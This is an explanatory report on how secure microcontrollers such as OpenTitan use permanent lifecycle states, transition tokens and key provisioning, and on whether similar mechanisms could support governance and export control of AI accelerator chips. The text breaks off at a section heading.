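# Permanent lifecycle states in secure microcontrollers as a model for governing AI chips

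## What is a lifecycle state, and why apply the idea to AI chips?

A lifecycle state is a recorded stage in a chip's life that determines which functions the hardware allows. Secure microcontrollers, the small single-chip computers that protect secret keys in products such as payment cards, go through factory testing, development, production, and later perhaps a return to the maker for fault analysis, or scrap. An engineer with the right equipment can inspect nearly every part of a chip in the testing state, but has no such access to a chip in production. In many designs, the move from one state to the next is permanent because the chip records it in memory that nobody can rewrite.

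Governments and researchers have been looking for ways to build rules about AI into the hardware it runs on. Most of their ideas rely on settings that some authority could adjust later. A permanent state is less flexible, and chip engineers know it far better than policy researchers do. Whether it would be useful on an AI chip depends partly on how it works and partly on what the chip is worth to its owner.

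### Why a testable chip is an insecure one

To find faults in a newly made chip, a tester has to set and read values deep inside it. That same access would expose any secrets the chip later holds. Goering (2004), in *Scan design called portal for hackers*, quotes Erik Jan Marinissen, then a principal scientist at Philips Research, as saying that good testing requires full control and a full view of the chip's internal state, and that these needs are "in complete contradiction to security requirements". Marinissen was still fairly optimistic, saying that proper control of the chip's life cycle would keep anyone from using the test features while the chip was in use with secrets in it.

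The conflict continues after the chip leaves the factory, because programmers need debug access, an electrical and software connection that lets them inspect or control a chip from outside. According to *Securing the debug interface of your devices* (2022), a guide from the British processor designer Arm, a debugger needs access to the chip's registers and memory, and sometimes its stored program code. An attacker with the same access could copy or alter the firmware (the built-in software that starts and runs a device) or read out the keys.

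Chip designers have handled debug access in two ways. In the approach Arm describes, debug access stays off until an authorised developer proves who they are. This is a changeable state, meaning a setting that an authorised party can later reverse. OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, is stricter. Its *Device Life Cycle* rules out any temporary unlocking in production, because an outsider could take over an unlocked chip without the chip's own processor detecting it. OpenTitan's production state is permanent, meaning a chip may move on from it but can never return to an earlier state. A reversible lock is only as secure as its keys. With a permanent state, neither a thief nor an owner who has made a mistake can return the chip to an earlier state.

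### The parts behind a lifecycle state

Permanence comes from one-time programmable (OTP) memory, which is on-chip memory, often made of fuses, whose bits can be set once and never reset. Setting a bit is like punching a hole in a train ticket, where a conductor can add more holes but nobody can fill one in. According to OpenTitan, a chip that has moved from lifecycle state A to state B therefore cannot return to A, though it can still move on to C if the design permits it.

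The root of trust reads this memory and acts on it. It is the small, protected part of a system that must work correctly for any other security check to be reliable. In a phone, for example, start-up code checks the operating system before it loads. If someone has corrupted that code, its checks can't be trusted. The root of trust also needs its own secrets, which the maker installs through provisioning. This step puts a chip's identity, keys and settings in place during manufacture, much as a card company gives each bank card its own secret key before posting it.

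With keys in place, a chip can check its own software. Secure boot is a start-up process that runs only firmware signed with an accepted key, so a phone won't run an operating system from anyone but its maker. But old firmware also has a valid signature, and it may contain a flaw that the maker has since fixed. Rollback protection records a minimum version and stops the chip from accepting anything older. If the minimum is version 5, the chip rejects version 4 even if its signature is valid.

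Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware and settings, which gives outsiders evidence of the chip's internal state. A company with thousands of servers can use it to check remotely that each machine is running the software it should be.

PSA Certified's *Platform Security Model* (2023), an industry framework published by Arm for connected devices, sets ten security goals, the second of which is that a device should support a security lifecycle. A device's security state depends on its software versions, hardware configuration, debug port status and phase of life, such as development, deployment, returns or end-of-life. The device must be able to attest to its state, and it may have to tie sensitive data to that state so that, for example, a key becomes unavailable during debugging. Attestation matters most for governance because it lets a distant party learn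 what stage a chip is in without taking the owner's word for it. However, PSA Certified describes certification as an assessment, not a guarantee that a device is free of vulnerabilities.

### Why governments look to AI hardware

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip built to train and run AI models. Many people call these chips GPUs because the best-known ones descend from graphics processors. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes them from gaming GPUs by their high memory bandwidth and specialised features for AI work. Accelerators are far more complex than microcontrollers. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 billion transistors, and a leading developer may use more than 100,000 H100s to train its models.

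AI chips appeal to regulators mostly because they are physical objects. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms and share them worldwide, whereas a seller can withhold a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that large training runs are detectable, because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity, and that computation can be counted. The European Union's AI Act already uses such a count, presuming that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

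These chips are also made by only a few firms. O'Gara and colleagues name Nvidia for design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for fabrication, and the Dutch company ASML among the suppliers of manufacturing equipment. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, a small number of actors, "often just one", dominate several key steps of the supply chain. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000, so a rule confined to them would barely affect the rest of the electronics industry.

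This case has two weak points. First, the counting is less reliable than it sounds. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. That is a reason to build governance functions into the hardware. Second, supply may not stay concentrated. Ansari expects the period in which a handful of firms could build in such functions to last about as long as it takes to develop them.

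### The two reports of January 2024

The current idea of governing AI through functions in its chips developed in the United States, out of a debate about export controls. The US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Enforcement was poor. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) explains that neither exporters nor officials could reliably tell who held a chip after it left the country. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Setting up a shell company takes days and a few thousand dollars, but investigators can take years to expose one. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked for hardware-based solutions that would limit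 the training of large models with worrying capabilities, and suggested it might exempt chips with such features from the controls.

Two reports followed within three months. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first, *Secure, Governable Chips*, on 8 January 2024. The report introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms" for secure physical mechanisms, built into chips or associated hardware, on which governments could base rules that change over time. Its case relied heavily on precedent. Apple already used on-chip functions to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google used them to verify remotely that the chips in its data centres were uncompromised. AMD, Intel and Nvidia were also selling chips with many of the necessary features.

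CNAS said in its report that these features would need hardening, because firms had not typically designed the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate protection. CNAS also highly valued adjustability, which is close to the opposite of a permanent state. It imagined a government changing its export rules through a software update, and its example design required chips to have current firmware and, where applicable, a current operating licence.

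Ten days later RAND, a US policy research organisation, published the second report, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), an 81-page working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. Its subtitle refers to exemptions, and the paper discusses two mechanisms that could limit the uses of US-designed high-performance chips, along with the threats to them. O'Gara and colleagues describe one idea from the paper, the "fixed set", which is a group of accelerators configured in advance to exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. This makes it hard to assemble many groups into one large training system. By December 2024 CNAS was also using RAND's abbreviation, HEM, for "hardware-enabled mechanisms", and the term now covers any function built into AI hardware to verify or enforce a rule about the hardware's location or use.

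That is a wide category, and CNAS warned that it can include bad designs such as the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a back door that let officials access private data. Rohlf (2024), in a sceptical essay on both January reports, likened the whole approach to the digital locks that media companies put on films and music. Rohlf also described a trade-off that applies directly to permanent states. A pure hardware mechanism is harder to defeat but costs more per chip and is less flexible if it needs updating, while firmware is cheaper and more adaptable but tends to have the same kinds of flaws as other software.

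Both reports predate the current export policy. On 13 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security formalised a decision to permit exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable accelerators to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that policy has yet to resolve what end state the controls are meant to reach. The rules changed a lot in two years, which is probably a reason to be cautious about writing any rule into memory that nobody can rewrite.

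### A comparison without a literature

None of the surveys consulted here lists lifecycle states as a tool for governing AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues cover four mechanisms: verifiable reports on training and use, checks on how chips are connected, location verification, and licences that a chip needs to run. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) includes location checks, tamper-resistant hardware and the enforcement of usage restrictions in its entries on computing hardware. Neither list is presented as complete, so a proposal may exist elsewhere. The closest published idea is perhaps a requirement in the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) that bypassing a chip's compliance check must leave the device permanently inoperable, though this is a penalty for tampering and not a recorded lifecycle state.

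Ansari offers a plausible reason for the gap. Policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists write most of the work on governing AI hardware and seldom go into the engineering, while hardware engineers seldom write about governance. The two fields do sometimes overlap. Ansari reports that one group of governance researchers recommends OpenTitan as a possible basis for a processor that would watch over an AI chip, but they are interested in its root of trust. Because few sources cover both subjects, the comparison has to draw on chip documentation and governance papers separately.

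To use permanent lifecycle states, AI accelerators would need the right hardware, and the states would have to hold against a new kind of opponent. A bank that issues a payment card wants the card's protections to work, but the owner of a smuggled accelerator wants the chip's protections to fail, has physical access to it, and may have a government's money to spend. Rohlf makes a similar point about the iPhone, whose security hardware has held up well in recent years, arguing that anyone trying to defeat an export control would invest far more than people put into unlocking phones.

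The economics of microcontrollers may not carry over to AI chips. A maker that scraps a faulty microcontroller loses very little, but an accelerator is expensive and often scarce, and its owner may want to repair, sell or move it for years after the purchase. O'Gara and colleagues already face a similar problem with the fixed set, in which the hardware ties each chip to its neighbours. Accelerators in large clusters fail often enough that operators have to swap units from time to time, and O'Gara and colleagues list how to replace a broken chip securely as an open research question.

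## How does a secure microcontroller move from testing to operation?

OpenTitan is a useful design to follow because its developers have published every lifecycle state, the rules for moving between states, and how the chip records them. It is also a working product. Google announced in *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) that the chipmaker Nuvoton had started making the first production-ready chips. By March 2026 they were on sale inside Chromebooks, and Google expected to have them in its data centres later that year (*OpenTitan shipping in production*, 2026).

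lowRISC, a British non-profit company, maintains the OpenTitan design. According to its *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026), the first chip, Earl Grey, was in mass production by July 2026, and design work on its successor would run into the first half of 2027. A company can also build OpenTitan into a larger chip, using a version that OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls Darjeeling. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, the German research institute independently tested engineering samples and production chips for resistance to a strong attacker before their use in servers.

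OpenTitan's documents distinguish the silicon creator, which makes the chip and gives it its first identity, from the silicon owner, whose code the chip runs. One company may be both, but many of the rules below only make sense if the two parties don't fully trust each other.

### The nine states

A new chip starts in the RAW state, with all its lifecycle memory blank, and can only move to another state. In TEST_UNLOCKED, the chip can run code, engineers can debug it, and factory machines can run manufacturing tests and reach its memory by routes that bypass the normal protections. TEST_LOCKED disables all of these functions so the silicon creator can send unfinished chips between factories without much fear of theft.

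After testing, a chip goes into one of three operational states. PROD is for chips in ordinary use. DEV is for engineers who need to debug software they are writing. PROD_END works exactly like PROD, except that the chip can never go back to its maker for full analysis. That analysis happens in RMA ("return material authorization"), the return state. SCRAP is for dead chips. INVALID covers every memory pattern that matches none of the other eight states.

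This table combines OpenTitan's lists of permitted functions and moves. "Token" means someone must present a secret value before the chip makes the move.

| State | Runs code | Debugging | Manufacturing tests | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAW | No | No | No | TEST_UNLOCKED (token); SCRAP |
| TEST_LOCKED | No | No | No | TEST_UNLOCKED, DEV, PROD or PROD_END (token); SCRAP |
| TEST_UNLOCKED | Yes | Yes | Yes | DEV, PROD or PROD_END (token); TEST_LOCKED, RMA or SCRAP |
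| DEV | Yes | Yes | No | RMA (token); SCRAP |
| PROD | Yes | No | No | RMA (token); SCRAP |
| PROD_END | Yes | No | No | SCRAP |
| RMA | Yes | Yes | Yes | SCRAP |
| SCRAP | No | No | No | None |
| INVALID | No | No | No | None |

The table shows that a chip can go from TEST_UNLOCKED to TEST_LOCKED and back, but it never returns to a state it has left. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* lists eight numbered unlocked test states and seven locked ones, which the chip goes through in order: unlocked 0, locked 0, unlocked 1, locked 1 and so on. The silicon creator can therefore lock a chip for transport at most seven times.

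Any chip in a valid state can move to SCRAP without a token, and OpenTitan does not require the owner's consent. But a chip never scraps itself as a defence. If its alarm system detects an attack, software can have the chip enter a temporary imitation of SCRAP, which shuts everything down until the next power cycle. The INVALID state exists to catch corrupted memory, hardware failures and active attacks. A chip cannot leave this state, so one with badly corrupted lifecycle memory is permanently disabled, like a scrapped chip, even though nobody decided to scrap it.

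### DEV and PROD are alternatives

In OpenTitan, a chip leaves testing for one of three states, DEV, PROD or PROD_END, and can never enter either of the other two. A chip used in the laboratory in DEV therefore cannot later move to PROD for sale.

The DEV and PROD states are probably separate because someone with debug access to a DEV chip can inspect and change what its processor is doing. If that chip could later become a production chip, its buyer would have to trust everyone who had handled it before. Because the states are separate and the hardware blocks the installation of root secrets during testing, a PROD chip has never allowed debugging while it held those secrets.

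The chip's memory enforces the fork as well as its control logic. OpenTitan records the lifecycle state in 20 small blocks of one-time programmable memory, called words. Each word can hold one of six values, running from blank to full. Every value keeps all the bits of the one before it and sets some more, so a word can go up the scale but never down. Five of the 20 words are enough to tell DEV, PROD, PROD_END and RMA apart. With the six values numbered from 0 (blank) to 5 (full), and the last test state and SCRAP added for comparison, OpenTitan's encoding looks like this:

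| State | Word 0 | Word 4 | Word 8 | Word 12 | Word 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEST_UNLOCKED7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DEV | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| PROD | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PROD_END | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| RMA | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| SCRAP | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A move is physically possible only if no number falls. A chip can't go from DEV to PROD because word 4 would have to drop from 2 to 1 and word 8 from 3 to 2. It can't go from PROD to DEV either, because word 12 would have to drop from 2 to 1. Both DEV and PROD can move to RMA, since every number rises. PROD_END can't, because its last two words would have to drop from 4 to 3. PROD also can't become PROD_END, so an owner who wants chips that nobody can reopen has to choose PROD_END before the chips leave testing.

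OpenTitan claims only that this encoding makes forbidden jumps "difficult". The memory cannot lose bits, but the chip could still misread it. So at every start-up, the chip reads the lifecycle record three times, the last time in reverse order, and checks that the results agree.

Because of the fork, a company that uses these chips has to keep a separate stock of DEV parts, which is a small expense when the microcontroller is cheap.

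### Tokens and the limit of 24

A transition token is a secret value that someone must present before the chip will move to certain states. OpenTitan uses four, each 128 bits long:

- RAW_UNLOCK opens a new chip for testing. It is the same for every chip of a given design, and the silicon creator builds it into the circuitry.
- TEST_UNLOCK reopens a chip that the creator has locked for transport.
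- TEST_EXIT moves a chip out of testing and into DEV, PROD or PROD_END.
- RMA_UNLOCK moves a DEV or PROD chip into the return state. It is different for every chip, so a leaked copy opens only one.

The creator may choose whether the TEST_UNLOCK and TEST_EXIT tokens also differ from chip to chip. A chip that fails in TEST_UNLOCKED does not need an RMA token, presumably because it has no root secrets to protect yet.

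The chip stores a hash of each token instead of the token itself. A hash is the result of a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. When someone presents a token, the chip hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A person who read the stored hashes would still not have a token that the chip accepts.

OpenTitan also limits each chip to 24 transition attempts over its lifetime, successful or not, to stop anyone from guessing tokens by trial and error. A 128-bit token has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so guessing one would be hopeless even without the limit, but the limit would make much shorter tokens safe too. A 32-bit token has about 4.3 billion possible values, so someone with 24 guesses would have roughly a 1 in 179 million chance of finding it.

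The chip adds one to its count of attempts, in memory that nobody can reset, before it checks the token. If it checked first, an interruption between the check and the count could leave a wrong guess unrecorded. According to OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide*, failed attempts count toward the limit just as successful ones do. After every attempt, the chip also stops working until it restarts, which slows repeated guessing.

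Even a chip that went through all 15 test states, entered PROD and later came back for analysis would have used only 17 of its 24 attempts. Accidental failed attempts also count, so a factory machine that kept sending the wrong token could use up the rest. After the last attempt, the chip stays in its current state. If that state were PROD, the chip would presumably keep working normally, but if it later failed, its maker could never unlock it to find out why.

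### How a return makes production secrets unreachable

To find the fault in a failed chip, the maker's engineers need the full access that ended when the chip entered production. But the chip may still hold the owner's secrets, which the owner may not want to share with the maker.

Before an OpenTitan chip enters RMA, its hardware wipes all the owner's code and data from flash, the rewritable memory that keeps its contents without power. The chip enters RMA only after it has confirmed the erasure, so a chip with flash too damaged to erase presumably couldn't enter RMA.

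Erasure alone would not be enough, because the chip's root key is in permanent memory and survives. OpenTitan deals with this by never using the root key directly. Instead the chip calculates its working keys afresh, and the lifecycle state is one of the ingredients. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* sets out a chain of calculations, which in simplified form is:

- creator key = F(root key, lifecycle state, other inputs)
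- intermediate key = F(creator key, creator seed, software tag)
- owner key = F(intermediate key, owner seed, software tag)

F is a one-way function that gives a completely different result if any input changes. The other inputs to the creator key include the chip's identifier and a fingerprint of its built-in start-up code. The seeds are additional secret values stored in flash memory, and the software tag ties the keys to approved firmware.

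Suppose an owner encrypted a file with a key from the end of this chain while the chip was in PROD. After a return, the hardware feeds "RMA" into the first calculation instead of "PROD", which changes the creator key and every key after it. Software cannot get the old keys by supplying "PROD", because the hardware supplies the state. The chip cannot go back to PROD, so in OpenTitan's words the keys "can never be re-created". The owner seed has also been erased, which would itself prevent the file's key from being re-created.

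This protects the owner from an untrustworthy silicon creator, which controls the RMA tokens and could in principle use one on a chip that had not failed. The creator would then have full debug access to the chip, but it could not read the owner's encrypted data or impersonate the owner, because the keys that sign the chip's statements come from the same chain. The drawback is that an honest owner permanently loses anything encrypted with keys from that chain unless they have another copy.

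### Why PROD_END exists, and why there is no temporary unlocking

OpenTitan's lifecycle specification gives no reason for PROD_END. The most likely reason is to remove the silicon creator's control over returns. In PROD, erasure and the change of keys limit what the creator can do with an RMA token, but the owner still has to rely on the creator to guard the token. A chip in PROD_END cannot enter the return state, even with a token. This also rules out full analysis of failed chips, which could be a serious loss to the owner if many of them failed for the same unknown reason. PROD_END does not protect a chip from destruction, because moving a chip to SCRAP requires no token in any state.

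Alternatively, engineers could unlock a production chip for an hour and then lock it again. OpenTitan rejects this because someone might take over the chip undetected. According to the specification, a safe version would have to expire after a set time and a set number of restarts, so the chip would need a protected timer and a lasting record of its restarts. The chip would also have to issue a new random challenge for each unlock and check the signed reply, or someone could record an authorised request and reuse it.

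An engineer who finds a fault in a PROD chip can therefore either reproduce the fault on a DEV chip, where debugging is available, or put the faulty chip into RMA, which ends its working life.

OpenTitan's design has only one reversible unlock. It lets test chips move temporarily from RAW, the initial state, into the first test state without writing to permanent memory or adding to the count. This option is disabled in production silicon.

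### Ownership can change while the state stays the same

OpenTitan does not make everything permanent. It keeps a separate record of the chip's identity and owner, and part of that record is changeable.

A chip's identity state changes permanently from BLANK to CREATOR_PERSONALIZED once the silicon creator has installed its root secrets. After that, software can no longer read the secrets. The ownership state is stored in flash and can switch repeatedly between LOCKED_OWNERSHIP, in which the chip belongs to a particular owner and runs that owner's code, and UNLOCKED_OWNERSHIP, in which it is ready for a new owner. The manufacturing state remains PROD during these changes of ownership state.

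OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* gives resale as an example. The seller wipes any secrets from the chip, authorises the unlocking with a signature, and approves the buyer's keys. While the chip is between owners, its attestation reports that it is unlocked and names neither party. The silicon creator can also approve a new owner, but it cannot unlock a chip that still belongs to someone else, so a company returning chips to the creator for resale has to unlock them first.

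Resale and return for analysis both erase what the old owner stored on the chip. After resale, the chip goes back into use with new keys, whereas after a return it can only move to the SCRAP state. The silicon creator can also make ownership permanent by selling a version of the chip with ownership transfer disabled.

Flash also holds an ownership state called EOL, for "end of life". Software manages this state, and OpenTitan leaves software free to define it differently from SCRAP, the only state that puts the hardware permanently out of use. A chip's records could therefore list it as retired while its hardware was still able to run code.

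### One chip from wafer to scrap

Consider a chip that passes all its tests, goes into service and fails a few years later. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes the factory stages.

The chip begins in the RAW state as part of a wafer, the thin disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. A test machine presents the RAW_UNLOCK token, and the chip moves to TEST_UNLOCKED0, using the first of its 24 attempts. The machine calibrates the analogue circuits, checks that everything works, and writes a unique identifier into permanent memory. The identifier can include the wafer's batch and the chip's position on the wafer. The machine also stores the tokens for the later test stages. At this point, the chip has not lost any functions.

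Before the chip goes to the packaging company, the machine moves it to TEST_LOCKED0, its second transition. The chip can't run anything in this state, so a thief would get very little from it. At the packaging company, a machine presents TEST_UNLOCK and the chip enters TEST_UNLOCKED1, its third transition. The chip regains all its functions but has permanently used up one of its eight unlocked test states.

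After a second round of tests, the machine presents TEST_EXIT and the chip enters PROD, its fourth transition. This transition removes more options than any earlier one. Manufacturing tests and debugging are no longer available, and the chip can never become a DEV or PROD_END part.

The silicon creator installs the root secrets only at this point. OpenTitan's *Manufacturing Firmware* places this step in the final manufacturing stage, called "personalized". The creator installs the RMA token at the same time. OpenTitan allows a transition that requires a token only after that token is stored and the memory containing it is locked, so a chip that failed between entering PROD and receiving its RMA token would be unable to enter the return state. Once the secrets are in place, software can no longer read or replace them. The creator then loads the first firmware and ships the chip.

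The owner takes possession, installs its own code and uses the chip's keys to encrypt data. None of this changes the lifecycle state. When the chip starts to fail, the owner sends it back, and the silicon creator presents the RMA token for that chip. The chip erases the owner's code and data and moves to RMA, its fifth transition. Its production keys are now inaccessible. The engineers can use every test function again, but they cannot put the chip back into service, even if they find that the fault was trivial or in another part of the product.

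When they have finished, they may move the chip to SCRAP, its sixth and last transition. The chip can then no longer run code, but someone with the right equipment can still read its lifecycle state through the one connection that stays open. The chip can't sign this reading because the part that produces its keys no longer works, so a distant authority would have to trust whoever took the reading.

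### How other schemes compare

Many designs follow the same general sequence. OpenTitan's description of its permanent memory divides a typical chip's life into five stages: manufacturing, calibration and testing, provisioning, mission, and return. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* shows that Caliptra, an open root of trust for data-centre chips, uses the same names as OpenTitan for its earliest states.

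Nordic Semiconductor, a microcontroller maker, follows the lifecycle in PSA Certified's security model. Its *TF-M provisioning* lists three states for chips that need provisioning: "Device Assembly and Test", "PRoT Provisioning" (PRoT stands for "platform root of trust") and "Secured". The chip receives its unique keys and identity during provisioning and then becomes secured. OpenTitan has no separate provisioning state. It first closes the chip by moving it to PROD or one of the alternatives, then installs the root secrets.

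Arm's own security engine for larger chips also has manufacturing, secure and return states, according to *RSE provisioning* from Trusted Firmware-M, open-source security firmware for Arm processors.

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, divides a chip's life differently. The scheme for security chips that OpenTitan cites has seven phases: software development, chip development, chip manufacture, packaging, integration into a product, personalisation and everyday use. Each phase has a responsible party, such as the packaging manufacturer or the consumer, whereas OpenTitan's states determine what the hardware will do. The first two phases end before any chip exists, and there is no separate phase for returned chips. OpenTitan's developers say only that their lifecycle "may support" the scheme's requirements and do not claim certification.

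The largest difference is in debugging. Arm's *Requirements*, a set of rules for secure storage software, refers to a "recoverable" debug state for the root of trust, in which certain keys are unavailable. The name implies that a chip can enter this state for debugging and later leave it. OpenTitan also withholds production keys from anyone with debug access, but it does so by ending the chip's working life. Under Arm's scheme, an engineer could diagnose a fault and put the same chip back into service, provided the owner trusts whoever controls entry to the debug state.

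## Who installs the keys, and what power do they keep?

A chip's keys are usually installed after the silicon is made, though people often describe this as happening "at fabrication". A foundry, the factory that makes the silicon, prints the same pattern on every chip of a given design. A test machine has to add any secret that differs from chip to chip later, when it can power up each chip and write to its memory. It does this either at wafer test, before the wafer is cut into separate chips, or at package test, after each chip has its protective case. Package test often takes place at a contractor's site.

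The silicon creator can be several companies. In OpenTitan's example, one firm designs the chip, a foundry makes it and tests the wafers, a contractor packages it and runs the final tests, and a fourth party manages provisioning. Some chipmakers keep the work in-house. NXP creates and injects keys at its own manufacturing sites, and its *Trust Provisioning Service for Secure Manufacturing* reports a total of more than 35 billion parts.

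### From wafer test to a signed certificate

OpenTitan assumes that neither the foundry nor the packaging contractor can keep secrets secure. Apart from the chip itself, only the provisioning appliance may handle secrets on the factory floor. This appliance is a local server attached to a hardware security module (HSM), a protected device that signs data without revealing its keys.

A chip receives its unlock tokens unencrypted at wafer test, so whoever runs the test machine could presumably read them. This is less serious because the chip holds no root secrets yet. Before the locked wafers leave for the packaging site, an appliance can also send the chips' identifiers and tokens, encrypted, to a cloud service run for the creator.

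Once a packaged chip is in an operational state, the tester loads signed personalisation software. Before the chip receives any secrets or a certificate, the appliance checks that it is genuine. The chip sends its identifier, a public key, and a tag that only a real chip or the appliance should be able to calculate. If the tag is wrong, the tester stops.

OpenTitan then allows two ways to give the chip its secrets. With injection, the appliance generates the secrets and encrypts them so that only that chip can read them. With self-generation, the chip produces its own secrets from an on-chip source of randomness and sends out only a public key. In both cases the appliance signs a certificate, a statement that the public key belongs to a genuine chip, and sends the certificate to a registry where future owners can look it up.

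The method affects how many people the owner has to trust. Injected secrets exist outside the chip for a time, so everyone who later relies on them must trust that nobody kept a copy. A chip that generates its own secrets avoids this problem, provided its source of randomness is sound and its circuits work as designed.

Both methods also depend on trusting the contractors. OpenTitan's check that a chip is genuine assumes that the foundry does not collude with the packaging company, although the developers are considering some mitigations. The assumption seems reasonable for two companies with reputations to protect, but it is weaker if one government has legal power over both.

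### Keeping keys from the factory

Nvidia has published a procedure for the same problem in its Jetson products, which are small computers that other manufacturers build into their own devices. Those manufacturers need to write their own keys into the chip's fuses, often in a factory they don't fully trust. According to Nvidia's *Factory Secure Key and Expansion Key Provisioning*, the process works like this:

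1. The manufacturer sends Nvidia a public key, and Nvidia uses it to encrypt a provisioning key and send it back.
2. At a secure site, the manufacturer uses the provisioning key to encrypt and sign a file containing the fuse settings.
3. The factory receives only the encrypted file and loads it onto each device.
4. The chip decrypts the file with a matching key that it already holds, and sets its fuses.

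The factory learns whether the operation succeeded without ever needing to see the keys.

The matching key comes from root keys that Nvidia builds into the chip at fabrication, in read-only memory on the Orin generation and in the circuitry on the newer Thor. In an earlier version of the guide, Nvidia describes 64 such keys, 46 of which it could assign to manufacturers. That was too few as the number of customers grew, so Nvidia began calculating a separate key for each customer from a single root key.

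This protects the manufacturer from the factory, but not from Nvidia. The same key encrypts and decrypts the file, and Nvidia generated the root from which that key is derived. Nvidia could therefore presumably recreate any customer's provisioning key and decrypt that customer's file if it obtained a copy. A robot maker may not mind, since it already depends on Nvidia for the chip. The encryption is optional, and Nvidia tells customers who skip it to set the fuses in a secure environment. Jetson is a separate product line from Nvidia's data-centre accelerators, so this isn't evidence of how Nvidia provisions an H100.

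### Caliptra's three arrangements

Caliptra, the open root of trust for data-centre chips, is closer to the hardware that concerns AI governance. Each chip calculates an identity key from a secret seed in its fuses, then produces a certificate request that somebody has to sign. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem* (Trippel, Munjal and colleagues) describes three commercial arrangements, which differ in who signs the request.

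| Arrangement | Whose test equipment installs the seed | Who endorses the identity | What the owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor and owner are the same | Owner's | Owner, immediately or later | A chip from its own provisioning system |
| Vendor builds for a particular owner | Vendor's | Owner, when the chips arrive | A chip with a seed but no endorsed certificate |
| Vendor builds for the open market | Vendor's | Vendor | A fully provisioned chip, except for random values added in the field |

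The first arrangement would suit a cloud company that designs chips for its own data centres. Nobody outside the company vouches for the chip. That is fine for the company's own security, but a regulator using the chip's attestation would have to trust the company it was regulating.

In the second arrangement, the owner signs the certificate but the vendor's equipment installs the seed, so the owner must still trust the vendor's factory. The signature does let the owner make the final decision on which chips join its fleet, because a chip that never reached the owner would have no endorsed identity.

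The third is probably the nearest match for an accelerator sold to many buyers. The vendor vouches for every chip, so a regulator could check them all against one authority, but the regulator would also be relying on that authority for all of them.

CHIPS Alliance recommends that the endorsing authority keep its key in a hardware security module on an isolated manufacturing network, but its guide doesn't cover the security of the wider provisioning system. A company can use the Caliptra name without following the guide, so two chips with the same open root of trust could have been handled very differently in the factory. After delivery, Caliptra lets the owner add random values to fuses that the factory left blank, presumably so that a leaked factory seed would not be enough to recreate every later key.

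Sources differ somewhat on how much a manufacturer should do. NIST's *Factory Provisioning Open House Deep Dive* (2025), a presentation from the US standards agency, lists among its aims advocating that manufacturers provision the identity of connected devices. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, requires that buyers be able to take over completely. Its *Secure Boot* gives the example of a customer using its own keys to invalidate the supplier's.

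These positions are compatible if identity and control are separate, so that the maker can vouch for what a chip is while the buyer decides what it runs. OpenTitan's *Security* includes both among its guarantees. Control over what runs is the greater power. IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* defines a device's firmware owner as whoever controls what the device runs, regardless of who wrote the firmware.

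### What the creator can still do after the sale

An OpenTitan chip runs two stages of the creator's software before the owner's. The first is fixed in the silicon. The creator can replace the second after manufacture by signing a new version, according to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*. This second stage is powerful because it runs before any of the owner's code and can read all of the chip's memory that has not already been closed off.

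OpenTitan gives the owner some protection from the creator. Once a chip has an owner, that owner controls software updates, so the creator can sign a new version but apparently can't install it alone. The owner can also inspect the creator's software at any time. A fingerprint of that software goes into the chip's identity, so a different version would produce a different identity.

OpenTitan also lets the creator withdraw its endorsement of a chip by publishing a list of revoked certificates. The chip keeps working, but anyone who checks the list will stop trusting its attestations. For governance, this may be the most useful power the creator keeps, because it requires no access to the chip and destroys nothing. However, it has no effect on an owner who never needs to show anyone an attestation.

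The creator also keeps the RMA token, but using it gives no access to the owner's old keys. The creator doesn't know the owner's root secret either, because the OpenTitan chip generates it at random during the change of ownership. However, the chip uses the creator's second-stage software to do this, so the owner still has to trust that code or read it.

A large buyer can avoid some of this dependence. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes the keys that verify the first updatable stage of start-up code. They are written to permanent memory during factory testing, and either the creator or the owner may manage the ones for normal use. A key can go from blank to provisioned to revoked, but never back. A buyer that managed these keys could approve its own early start-up code, which would give it much of the power that the creator normally keeps. A regulator could then no longer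 rely on the creator to exercise that power.

### Changing owners

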